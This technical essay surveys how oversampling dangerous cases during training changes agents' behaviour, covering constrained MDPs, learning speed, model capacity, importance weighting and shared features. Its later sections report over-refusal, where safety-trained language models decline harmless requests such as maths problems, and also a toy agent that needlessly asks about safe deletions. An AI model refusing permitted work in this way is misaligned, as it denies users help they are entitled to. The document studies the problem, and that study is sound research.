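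Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the problem as a linear program in which the penalty on failures, λ, is an extra variable. If λ is fixed, this is an ordinary problem with the penalty subtracted from the reward, and the training mix does not affect the best policy, as in the last section. But the program has to find λ along with the values of the states, and the best λ depends on how common each state is.

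The agent trained on the 50% mix would be overcautious in deployment, where 1% of jobs are hazardous. It would work slowly in 94% of hazardous jobs, although it could work fast in all of them and stay within the failure limit. Its failure rate would be about half the limit, and it would lose a small amount of reward, 0.0047 per job on average.

In that example the agent still works fast in every routine job, but it can become cautious in routine jobs too. Suppose that working slowly in a hazardous job has a risk of 0.3% instead of none. If 60% of jobs are hazardous, they add a risk of 0.18% even if the agent works slowly in all of them. That leaves 0.02% of the 0.2% allowance, which is enough for it to work fast in only half of the routine jobs, even though it can tell that they are routine.

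A shared limit can also make an agent less careful. Suppose the developer in version A lets the agent ask at most one question per ten episodes on average. In deployment, where one volume in 1,000 is an only copy, the agent can ask about every only copy. In a training mix where one in five is, there are twice as many only copies as permitted questions, so the best policy within the limit asks about half of them and deletes the rest. This is a clear exception to the claim, because nothing about these volumes is ambiguous when the labels are always right and each action has a certain result.

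The proof in the last section fails here because it assumed that a policy can improve by copying another from any state both reach. Under a shared limit, copying the more rewarding behaviour may use up allowed risk that is needed elsewhere. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that when a limit applies to the expected frequencies of states and actions, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. A limit that applies to each run separately avoids this problem.

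Tercan and Ozay also measured the effect in a task with a full table. They divided the positions and speeds of a pendulum into 2,500 states with seven possible actions in each, and calculated the best policies exactly, so unfinished learning could not explain the results. The task was to hold the pendulum upright above a body of water, with limits on the time it spent submerged and the energy used to push it. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little energy, so the policy calculated for such starts could push very hard in states it seldom reached and still stay within the energy limit. Under most other mixes of starting states, it broke that limit. The policies calculated for starts at the bottom, or for all starts equally, used weaker pushes, sometimes weaker than necessary.

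The researchers then tested each policy under 100 random mixes. A policy passed if it stayed within both limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible reward. The policy for starts near the top passed under 33 mixes, the one for starts at the bottom under one, and the one for equal starts under 51. In an ordinary task without limits, a single best policy would have passed under all 100.

A developer who wants to oversample danger can avoid this in several ways. They could fix the penalty for a failure in advance instead of limiting the average, or weight the training episodes so that the average reflects deployment proportions. They could also apply the limit to each kind of job separately, so that the agent would work fast in 4% of hazardous jobs under any mix. That is stricter than a pooled limit would be in deployment, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of how common hazardous jobs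 are.

### Stopping before training has finished

The last exception disappears with enough training, but training has to stop at some point. As the first section showed, if one volume in 1,000 is an only copy, 1,000 episodes have a 37% chance of including none. For a 95% chance of at least one, the developer needs about 3,000 episodes, or 14 if one volume in five is an only copy. A table can't fill in the entry for an unseen state from what the agent has learned about other states, so that entry keeps its starting value.

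Once the agent does meet a state, the share of that state in training sets how fast it learns there. Suppose the agent in version A adjusts its policy directly. It has one parameter θ for each state, and picks the better action there with probability π = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Each update moves θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward:

change in θ = α *d*(*s*) π(1 − π) [*Q*(*s*, better) − *Q*(*s*, worse)]

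The share *d*(*s*) is always positive, so it can't reverse the direction of an update, but it multiplies the size of every step. A state that comes up 200 times as often takes a two-hundredth as many updates to learn. The step size is also multiplied by the gap between the two action values, which is 100.5 for an only copy and 0.5 for a replaceable volume.

Starting from a policy that picks either action half the time, with a learning rate of 0.01, the agent needs roughly this many updates to choose correctly 99% of the time:

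| | Only copies 1 in 1,000 | Only copies 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about only copies | 108,000 | 540 |
| Delete replaceable volumes | 21,700 | 27,000 |

If training stops after 27,000 updates, an agent trained in deployment proportions still deletes about 4.5% of only copies, while an agent trained on the enriched mix deletes about 0.02%. The enriched mix makes the agent only slightly more cautious in safe cases: it asks about roughly 1% of replaceable volumes, compared with roughly 0.8% for the other agent. Both kinds of error shrink towards zero as training continues with either mix.

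Weighting the episodes back to deployment proportions would cancel the 200-fold gain on average, though the agent would still get a steadier signal. With a full table and no shared limit, it makes sense to correct for any change in the outcomes but leave the extra starting states unweighted. Ciosek and Whiteson weight everything and give each parameter its own learning rate to deal with the small steps.

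In theory, the gains could be much larger. Kompella and colleagues build on a guarantee for tabular Q-learning in which the number of samples needed is proportional to *L*/*c*³, where *L* is the share of the most common state-action pair in the agent's memory and *c* is the share of the rarest. If the agent tries both actions equally often, raising the share of dangerous cases in memory from one in 1,000 to one in five through copying alone lowers *L*/*c*³ by a factor of about ten million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the 200-fold gain calculated above is a better guide to what happens in a simple task. The formula also shows that oversampling can go too far, because safe cases become the rarer ones once dangerous cases fill more than half of the memory.

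Schaul and colleagues observed large gains from oversampling in an artificial task called Blind Cliffwalk. The agent moves along a line of states and must choose the right one of two actions in each. Any mistake ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. With ten states, an agent acting at random would earn the reward once in 1,024 attempts, so its memory contains many failures and hardly any successes. Tabular Q-learning that always replayed the most surprising experience needed far fewer updates than uniform replay, and the gap widened as the memory grew. The rare event here is a success rather than a disaster, but the difficulty is the same. Because the task is deterministic, the uneven replay introduced no lasting bias.

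Xu and colleagues used a table of values to compare their method with ordinary sampling in a small grid world, where a trained agent ended up in lava or got stuck in about 0.4% of episodes. Their method steers the lava to make these failures more likely, then uses weights to correct the estimated failure rate. It took an average of 552 episodes to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. The saving in time steps was smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884, because the steered episodes lasted longer. The two methods' estimates differed by less than 3%.

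Frank and colleagues found a similar advantage in random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare one. Ordinary learning still had a larger error than their method, even with 2,300 times as much experience. Both experiments measured how quickly a method can evaluate a fixed policy. Learning a new policy also requires trying alternatives, so the gains may not fully carry over.

If two training mixes produce different policies, a developer can continue both runs to check whether unfinished training is the cause. With a full table, a gap caused by different learning speeds will shrink. If the gap stays the same, it is more likely that oversampling has altered the outcomes or that a limit links the states.

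## Limited capacity: when the model cannot fit every state

A table can be exactly right about every state at once, so the training mix has nothing to trade off. A model with fewer adjustable numbers than there are states usually can't be. A common measure of how far its estimates are from the truth is the *mean squared value error*:

VE = Σₛ *d*(*s*) [ *V*(*s*) − *V̂*(*s*) ]²

Here *V*(*s*) is the true value of a state, *V̂*(*s*) is the model's estimate, and *d*(*s*) is again the state's share of training. A model's *capacity* is the range of functions it can represent. If that range is too narrow to fit every state, lowering the error in one state eventually raises it in another. The states' shares help determine whether that trade lowers the total weighted error, because an error in a state that makes up a fifth of training counts 200 times as much as the same error in a state that makes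 up a thousandth.

### A straight line through three volumes

Suppose the label in version A is now a number, *x*. Volumes marked 0 hold caches and volumes marked 1 hold test data, both of which are replaceable. Volumes marked 2 hold the only copy of their data. The agent sees the number, which is always right, so nothing is hidden. Asking is still worth 0.5 for every volume. The agent estimates the value of deleting with a straight line, *a* + *bx*, so it has two adjustable numbers for three kinds of volume. Training uses weighted least squares to pick the line with the lowest VE.

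| *x* | True value of deleting | Line, only copies 1 in 1,000 | Line, only copies 1 in 5 | Quadratic, any mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cache) | 1 | 1.20 | 15.4 | 1 |
| 1 (test data) | 1 | 0.60 | −27.9 | 1 |
| 2 (only copy) | −100 | 0.00 | −71.1 | −100 |

In both mixes, caches and test data each make up half of the episodes that don't involve an only copy. With deployment proportions, the line's value for only copies is off by 100, but the agent still makes the right choice every time, because the line's values of 1.20 and 0.60 are above 0.5 and its value of 0.00 is below. When one episode in five involves an only copy, the agent asks about all test data, even though the label shows that the data is replaceable.

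Each volume's error is the true value minus the estimate. For the best line, the products of each volume's error and its share of training must add up to zero, or else moving the whole line up or down would improve the fit. The three products must also add up to zero after each is multiplied by *x*, or else tilting the line would improve the fit. The products must therefore be in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1, so the size of each error is proportional to 1, 2 or 1 divided by that volume's share. Raising only copies' share of training from 0.1% to 20% cuts the error on them from 100 to about 29, and raises the error on test data from 0.4 to about 29.

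The deployment mix gives the right policy here partly by luck. If more than 1 in 799 episodes involve an only copy, which takes oversampling of about 25%, the estimate for test data drops below 0.5 and the agent starts asking about it. If fewer than 1 in 2,011 episodes do, the estimate for only copies rises above 0.5 and the agent deletes them.

Because of this caution, the agent trained on the enriched mix would earn a reward of about 0.75 per job in deployment, compared with 0.9995 for the best policy and 0.899 for a policy that deletes everything.

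Making the penalty smaller doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty for losing an only copy were 1 instead of 100, the line trained on the enriched mix would give deleting test data a value of 0.43, still below the value of asking. The line trained in deployment proportions would give deleting an only copy a value of 0.98, and the agent would delete it.

Two changes do work. The developer can weight the episodes back to deployment proportions, which recovers the first line exactly, including its large but harmless error about only copies. The developer can instead add an *x*² term. The curve 1 + 50.5*x* − 50.5*x*² passes through all three true values, so every bracket in the VE is zero and no mix can improve on it. Whether a model has enough capacity depends on the task. A fourth kind of volume, marked 3, would fit this curve only if deleting it were worth −302.

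This example is an exception to the claim even if "ambiguous" covers a model that blurs the difference between safe and dangerous cases. The enriched line distinguishes test data from only copies, since its estimates for them are 43 apart. A straight line can also flag the danger perfectly: *x* − 1.5 is positive for an only copy and negative for everything else. The problem arises because the line predicts values, when the agent only needs to choose an action. If the developer used a line to pick the action directly, with the agent deleting whenever 1.5 − *x* was positive, the model could represent the best policy. Kallus's result would then apply, so that policy would be best under every mix.

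Reducing capacity even further has the same effect as hiding the danger. A model with one parameter has to give all three volumes the same value, so its estimates would match those for the unlabelled volumes in version B.

### Weights in the approximate linear program

The state-relevance weights *c*, which drop out of the exact linear program, matter once the program has to use a simplified formula for the values. MIT's lecture note writes the approximate version as

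maximise *c*′Φ*r* subject to *T*Φ*r* ≥ Φ*r*

where Φ lists a few features of each state and *r* holds one adjustable number per feature. The note proves that solving this is the same as minimising the weighted error Σₛ *c*(*s*) |*J*∗(*s*) − (Φ*r*)(*s*)| among the candidates that satisfy the constraint, which again are never above the true costs.

The lowest possible cost is −1 for caches, −1 for test data and −0.5 for only copies. Only two straight lines could be the best fit. A flat line at −1 is exact for caches and test data but 0.5 too low for only copies. A line that rises from −1.5 through −1 to −0.5 is exact for test data and only copies but 0.5 too low for caches. The flat line fits better as long as caches have more weight than only copies. Raising the share of only copies from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 therefore doesn't change the fit, but once they pass a third of the mix, the rising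 line fits better. Neither error would cause a wrong choice in a one-step task, where the agent can compare the immediate costs. In a longer task, the agent compares actions partly by the estimated values of the states they lead to, so the same error could change what it does.

MIT's note also guides the choice of weights by bounding the performance lost by acting on approximate values. The loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the approximation error, with each state's error weighted by how often the resulting policy would visit it, counting later visits for less. This favours weights close to those visit frequencies. The frequencies depend on the policy, which depends on the weights, so the note suggests solving the program several times and adjusting the weights after each round.

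Taylor, Geer and Piekut (2014), in *An Analysis of State-Relevance Weights and Sampling Distributions*, extend the argument from weights to sampling. They study a version of the program that uses only a sample of states and limits the total size of the parameters. Each sampled state adds a term to the sum, so on average, sampling a region more often changes the objective as raising its weight would. The extra samples also add constraints there, so they have a larger effect than the weights alone.

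They tested both on a 25-by-25 grid with rewards in two corners and penalties in the other two. To find out which squares mattered, they ran the best policy for 25 steps from each of 10,000 random starting points and counted the visits. Drawing 20 samples in proportion to those visits gave more accurate values than drawing them evenly. Reversing the proportions, so that the squares the agent was least likely to visit were sampled most, reduced accuracy across the whole grid, especially on the most visited squares. Reversing the weights instead, with 200 evenly drawn samples, also made the estimates much worse.

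The grid results are a reason for caution about oversampling dangerous states, because a good policy avoids many of them. They also show that more samples in a region don't always improve accuracy there, since the reversed sampling did worse even where it sampled most. But Taylor and colleagues measured the accuracy of the values, not the harm from rare mistakes. They give the example of an aircraft, which in safe flight reaches only a small share of all possible speeds and attitudes, and suggest favouring accuracy in that share. A developer worried about recovering from a stall, though, might accept worse estimates in level flight to get better ones near the stall.

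### Misspecified models in statistics

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. For the three volumes, the straight line is misspecified but the quadratic is not. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the effect of misspecification under *covariate shift*, where inputs occur in different proportions in the training data than in later use. As Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) recount in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, ordinary fitting finds the model closest to the truth on the training inputs. If the model is misspecified, this fit can be very different from the best one for the later inputs, and weighting the examples corrects the difference. If the model is well specified, the weights are unnecessary because, given enough data, both sets of inputs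 lead to the same fit.

The proof resembles the one for tables. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short version for models that predict a probability for each possible outcome. On every input, another model's expected log-likelihood is lower than the true model's by the KL divergence between them, so the true model scores best whatever share of the data each input makes up. If the model class is misspecified, meaning it doesn't contain the true model, it may have no single model that is best on every input.

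The weights can also make the fit worse when data is limited. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of well-specified problems, unweighted fitting makes nearly the best possible use of the data, and that weighting needs more examples to do as well. But under some kinds of misspecification, weighting has the best worst-case guarantee. A developer who oversamples danger therefore has to judge whether the model is adequate before deciding whether to weight the episodes.

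A large model can be misspecified too. Gogolashvili and colleagues study kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. They prove that as the amount of data grows, the fit approaches the closest function the method can represent, and that if the method cannot represent the true function, which function is closest depends on how the examples are weighted. Their examples include a method restricted to smooth functions when the true function is not smooth. The value of a deletion can also lack smoothness, since a small difference in a path name may separate a harmless command from one that carries a penalty of 100. More capacity helps because it brings the closest available function nearer to the true one, so the weighting has less effect on the fit.

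### Why the effect fades in large networks

A modern neural network often has enough capacity to fit every training example perfectly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether giving one class more weight than another still affects such a network. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with more weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the proportion of test images they classified as dogs no longer had a clear relation to the class weights.

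The individual predictions also converged. For a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was the majority vote of nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. But the networks still misclassified between 15% and 20% of the test images, so the weighting could still have affected many of their mistakes.

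*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why the effect of weighting fades during training. In the usual loss for classification, an example that the network gets right by a margin *m* contributes about e^(−*m*). Multiplying that by a weight *w* gives e^(−(*m* − log *w*)), so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. If the network can separate the classes, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters, which increases every margin without limit. The reduction stays at 5.5, so the weight matters less and less. For a linear model, Xu, Ye and Ruan prove that the boundary approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights, as long as none is zero or infinite.

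It approaches that boundary very slowly. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The weights affect the size of the bound, and extra weight on examples close to the boundary can speed up training. For neural networks, Xu, Ye and Ruan prove a weaker result, that the size of the margin approaches the same maximum under any weights. Two networks with equal margins could still disagree about new cases.

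When a model can't separate the classes, the weights permanently affect the result. Xu, Ye and Ruan show that on the examples a linear model cannot separate, the weights determine the solution, just as the shares do for the three volumes. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can divide. After 10,000 passes, the linear classifier still favoured the class with more weight, while the neural network separated the crescents under every weighting. When Vo repeated the experiment with cats and dogs, using weight ratios up to 128:1, the effect of the weights had disappeared after about 230 passes.

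Some common training choices restore part of the effect. *L2 regularization* penalizes the squared size of the parameters, which stops the margins from growing without limit, so the fixed 5.5 still matters. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the influence of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The theory predicts this, because dropout does not penalize large parameters. The influence also persisted in a network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and vanished when they removed the normalization. Neither they nor the theory fully explain that result, since the final layer's parameters still grew large.

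Byrd and Lipton also found that weighting examples doesn't have the same effect as changing how many there are. When they removed some of the images of one class from the training set, the networks predicted the other class more often, and compensating weights didn't correct this. Vo got the same result with imbalances up to 16:1, even with L2 regularization. New examples can move the boundary because they add information that reweighting existing ones does not.

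With a table, replaying ten dangerous episodes a hundred times each has the same effect as collecting a thousand different ones, provided the outcomes keep their natural frequencies. With a network, the effects can differ, and the evidence that networks eventually ignore example weights applies mainly to replays. A thousand varied examples of only-copy volumes could shift the decision boundary for unfamiliar volumes, even in a network that fits all its training data.

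### What carries over to reinforcement learning

These experiments used fixed labels and long training, and reinforcement learning often has neither. The influence of the training mix also depends on the kind of loss. An agent that estimates values has to match specific numbers, so it can't keep improving by increasing the magnitude of its parameters. The mix stops influencing it only if it can fit the values accurately enough. An agent that adjusts its policy directly is more like a classifier, because it can keep pushing the probability of the better action towards 1.

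A KL penalty removes some of that freedom, much as L2 regularization does for a classifier. Suppose an agent uses a straight line in *x* to adjust the log-odds of deleting relative to a reference policy that treats all three volumes alike. With a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence, the ideal adjustments for the three volumes are 0.5/β, 0.5/β and −100.5/β. No straight line passes through those points, so the agent has to compromise, and the training mix affects the compromise. Without the penalty, a steep enough line could bring all three choices arbitrarily close to perfect.

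In longer tasks, the agent's learning targets also move, because its estimate for one state depends on its own estimates for later states. An error caused by limited capacity can therefore spread. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) built a small task to show this in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 100 and nearly always ends the task, while action 2 gives a reward of −10 and leads to a second state. In the second state, action 1 gives −35 and action 2 gives 30. The best policy picks action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second.

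The model has three parameters for the four action values. In the main test, its estimate for action 1 in the second state must be 1.25 times its estimate for action 1 in the first, although the true values are −35 in the second state and about 100 in the first. The agent chooses correctly in both states only if the parameter shared by these estimates settles between 20 and 24. Above 24, the losing action in the second state appears to be worth more than 30. Below 20, action 2 looks better in the first state, because it loses 10 and then leads to a reward of 30, for a total of 20.

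Santos and colleagues varied how much of the data on these two linked actions came from the first state. When about half did, the policy was right in both states. Below 48%, or between 52% and 65%, it was right in only one. Above 65%, it was wrong in both, because the inflated value of the second state made the detour to it look attractive. Collecting more data from the first state therefore eventually made the agent choose wrongly there, whereas in a one-step task with fixed targets, extra data on an action would at least have made its estimate more accurate.

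An agent that gathers its own data can also change the mix of data as it learns. When the agent in this task mostly chose the actions it currently estimated to be best, its estimates swung back and forth, and the swings were larger when it had a smaller memory of past experience. When it chose actions at random instead, it ended up with the right action only in the first state.

The data mix also mattered when the model had enough capacity. In six other environments, Santos and colleagues used models that could represent the true values exactly and trained them on fixed sets of recorded experience. Even when the data included every action in every state, the agents tended to earn less reward the further the mix was from what a good policy would produce. They suggest that such data slows the spread of value estimates from one state to the next. That would be a failure of training rather than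 capacity, so a large model alone doesn't guarantee the result proved for tables.

*Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) compared uniform replay with prioritized replay, which replays surprising experiences more often, on a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the end. When a table stored the values, prioritized replay made them accurate sooner. When a neural network estimated the values, the simplest form of prioritized replay made the overall error rise early in training before it fell. Panahi and colleagues suggest that the network may have used its capacity on a few oversampled experiences at the expense of other states.

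Their own follow-up suggests that moving targets caused the early rise in error more than limited capacity did. They computed the targets from an older copy of the network and updated that copy less often, which reduced the rise without adding any capacity. The network also had two hidden layers of 32 units, with more than 1,000 connections between them, to represent only 50 values. When the agent had to learn a policy as well, none of the prioritized methods consistently beat uniform replay.

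Stopping early may matter most in practice. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers typically stop after three or four. Byrd and Lipton had also turned off weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps parameters small, much as L2 regularization does. With standard training, the weights would therefore probably still affect the finished model, even though the network has enough capacity for that effect to disappear eventually.

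*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) changes only where a language model starts its attempts at a task, not the rewards or the learning objective. It favours starting points from which some attempts succeed and others fail, since the model learns little from attempts that all receive the same reward. This affects only the speed of learning if the model can represent the best policy and training finds it. When the model cannot represent that policy, the favoured points also have more influence over where the remaining errors fall.

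## Shared representations: how training on danger spreads to safe cases

A model with enough capacity can represent the right answer for every situation, but many settings of its parameters can fit the same finite set of examples and still give different answers in new cases. The setting that training reaches depends partly on which features the situations share, so an update on a dangerous case can change what the agent does in a safe one.

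### One update on a dangerous volume

Suppose the deletion requests in version A say either "clean up" or "wipe". As before, an accurate label shows whether the volume is replaceable. The agent has one weight for the word "wipe", one for the label "replaceable" and one for the label "only copy", and it estimates the value of deleting by adding the weights that apply. Weights of 0, 1 and −100, respectively, give the right value for every request, so this model has enough capacity, unlike the straight line in the last section.

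In training, requests about an only copy always happen to say "wipe", and requests about replaceable volumes always say "clean up". All weights start at 0, and α is 0.1. The first time the agent deletes an only copy, its error is −100, so the learning rule lowers the "wipe" and "only copy" weights by 10 each. This lowers the estimate for that request by 20. It also lowers the estimate for wiping a *replaceable* volume by 10, because the "wipe" weight is shared, even though the agent has never seen such a request.

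For any model that adds up weighted features, one update on case *x* changes the estimate for another case *x*′ by

α [*r* − *Q̂*(*x*)] φ(*x*)·φ(*x*′)

Here φ(*x*) lists the features of *x*, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, so the product φ(*x*)·φ(*x*′) counts the features that the two cases share. The product is 2 for the dangerous request with itself, 1 with the safe look-alike and 0 with a "clean up" request. In a table, each state has one feature of its own, so updating one state never affects another. A neural network's features change as it learns, but the formula still holds for a small step if φ(*x*) is the gradient, which lists how strongly each parameter affects the network's output for *x*.

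| Request | True value of deleting | Estimate after one deletion of an only copy | After full training without look-alikes | After full training with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up", replaceable | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Wipe", only copy | −100 | −20 | −100 | −100 |
| "Wipe", replaceable (the look-alike) | 1 | −10 | −49 | 1 |

Without look-alikes, the "wipe" and "only copy" weights always change together and end at −50 each. These weights fit the training data perfectly, but they make the agent ask about every request to wipe a volume. The result is the same whether the share of only copies is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5. Extra "clean up" requests don't affect it either, because they don't change the "wipe" weight. The agent can learn that the word "wipe" is harmless only from requests to wipe replaceable volumes.

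The correction takes longer when look-alikes are rarer. Suppose one episode in five involves an only copy and the agent learns the result of deleting in every episode. The estimated value of deleting look-alikes takes roughly 90,000 episodes to climb back above 0.5, the value of asking, if they make up one episode in 1,000, and roughly 1,100 if they make up one in ten. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest would never correct its estimate, because it would ask about every look-alike and never find out that deleting was safe.

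The first condition of the proof for tables is that training samples every state. Training without look-alikes violates this condition, but no training set for a language model can meet it.

### Remembering danger

Developers often want training to spread to situations it didn't cover. An agent that has learned to be careful with one customer's only backup should be careful with another's, without having to destroy it first to learn the lesson. OpenAI found evidence of this kind of spread in a language model after adding a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model's behaviour also improved in situations outside that training.

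The same overlap can make an agent forget a danger. Suppose an agent trained without look-alikes has weights of −50, 1 and −50, and then trains only on look-alikes. Its error on them starts at 50, so the "wipe" and "replaceable" weights each rise by 25. Its estimate for deleting an only copy rises from −100 to −75, although the new training included no only copies. Further training on other tasks could raise the estimate more.

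*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) argues that neural networks repeat catastrophes because they forget them. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains few examples of one. The network keeps training on other states, and those updates can change its estimate for the catastrophe, with few examples to correct it. A large penalty doesn't help once the agent's memory has discarded the episodes that contained it. If the agent stores its estimates in a table instead, the estimate for a dangerous state doesn't change until the agent returns there.

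A simple game called Adventure Seeker illustrates this. A player walks left or right on a hill, and the reward at each step equals the player's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Stepping past either end is fatal, so the best policy is to climb to some point short of the top and turn back. A deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate action values, quickly learned to avoid the cliff. With more training, however, it switched to always walking right and repeatedly went over the edge.

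Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability *F* of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The method stores the states shortly before each catastrophe in a separate memory, so they aren't lost as the agent improves. Each training batch for the second network is half these states and half safe ones. The agent subtracts λ*F* from its learning target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

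On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Results were mixed on three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised scores and reduced deaths on Asteroids, but on Seaquest it raised the score without changing the death rate much. On Freeway, an ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to play. The Freeway result concerns faster learning and provides little evidence about forgetting.

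Lipton and colleagues also tried oversampling by giving the ordinary DQN extra replays of the catastrophic states, but it did no better. The extra replays should have helped if the only problem were a lack of recent catastrophes. They suggest that the agent needs a warning about the states that lead up to a catastrophe. Their experience with Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, supports this. When the fear network gave a warning only in the last five moves before a fall, it was too late to recover. Moving learning targets, which seemed to cause trouble in Panahi and colleagues' later experiments, may also explain why oversampling didn't help.

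Fear can also reduce reward in safe states. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, a perfectly accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most λε. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1 in 40. That condition is hard to meet in a game where the highest rewards are right next to the cliff.

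### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

Language models trained to decline harmful requests also decline some harmless ones. This is known as *over-refusal*, and it closely matches the "wipe" example. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces much of it to harmless wording in the harmful training examples.

To isolate that wording, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewrite, they tried again. They call the results *refusal triggers*. GPT-4o then paraphrased each trigger at three levels, from a close rewording to a loose one that could drop several details.

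They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with its original safety training removed. Before fine-tuning, it refused about 4% of the triggers. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused 100% of the triggers and 96% of their loosest paraphrases. This is weak evidence about wording, because the training data contained no examples of helping, so refusing everything fitted it perfectly. A more useful test gave benign examples four-fifths of the training weight. The model then refused 71% of the triggers but only 45% of the loosest paraphrases. Over-refusal fell as the wording moved away from the harmful examples, as the overlap formula would predict.

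Xue and colleagues then paired the triggers with helpful answers and used them as safe training examples. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

| Share of requests refused | Before fine-tuning | With 22,000 generic safe examples | With 248 matched safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
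| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries (SQL-1k) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 20% | 100% | 97% |

The matched examples did much better but still left a lot of over-refusal. Xue and colleagues write that their data brings refusals below the starting level, but in this experiment refusals stayed above that level on all five kinds of harmless request. The model refused more than half of the requests in the two hardest sets.

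The model trained on 22,000 generic instructions still refused a surprising share of school mathematics problems, nearly all of them. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a different Llama 3 model trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals answered 59% of the look-alikes in OR-Bench. The comparison with Alpaca may therefore understate how much generic examples help.

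A second test by Xue and colleagues avoids this problem. They replaced the matched examples with GPT-4o's looser paraphrases, so the safe data still came from the same harmful requests. Refusals of general requests rose from 21% to 55% when each paraphrase could drop one detail, and to 60% when it could drop several. A close match therefore seems to matter. But the looser examples also made the model safer. It complied with about 4% of harmful requests in another test set, SORRY-Bench, compared with 8% for the matched examples.

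With reinforcement learning, caution spread more narrowly, mainly to requests that resembled the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues rewarded the same model according to an automatic check of its answers and penalised it for moving away from a reference policy. With generic safe examples, the model refused no mathematics problems and only 7% of general requests, but 98% of the hard look-alikes. Matched examples cut the last figure to 57%.

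### Overlapping gradients in language models

Training on a refusal changes the probability of refusing another request roughly in proportion to the overlap of the two requests' gradients. Lu and colleagues measured this overlap using 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes such as a question about killing a Python process, and 25 ordinary requests. The overlap between harmful requests and look-alikes was high throughout safety training. For one ordinary question about hurricanes, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% during training, though the model continued to answer it.

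They conclude that the developer should separate harmful requests from harmless look-alikes before teaching the model to refuse anything. Their method first trains the model to push the internal features of the two apart at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen, and then applies ordinary safety training. The share of OR-Bench look-alikes that Llama 3 answered rose from 59% to 85%, while its safety score fell from 93% to 91%. The model also became slightly worse at answering knowledge questions.

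The more obvious remedy is to add 250 look-alikes with helpful answers to the safety training, but this achieved less. It raised compliance on OR-Bench from 34% to 53% in one model, left it at 59% in Llama 3, and lowered it from 72% to 69% in the smallest model.

In Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, the explanation also takes account of what the model should do instead of refusing. For a harmless look-alike, let *m* be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct helpful answer. One small training step on harmful requests changes *m* by about

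η (*g*_refuse − *g*_help) · *ḡ*

where η is the learning rate, *ḡ* is the average gradient of the loss on the harmful requests, and *g*_refuse and *g*_help are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse the look-alike or to help with it. The model leans towards refusal if *ḡ* overlaps more with *g*_refuse than with *g*_help. Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama 2.

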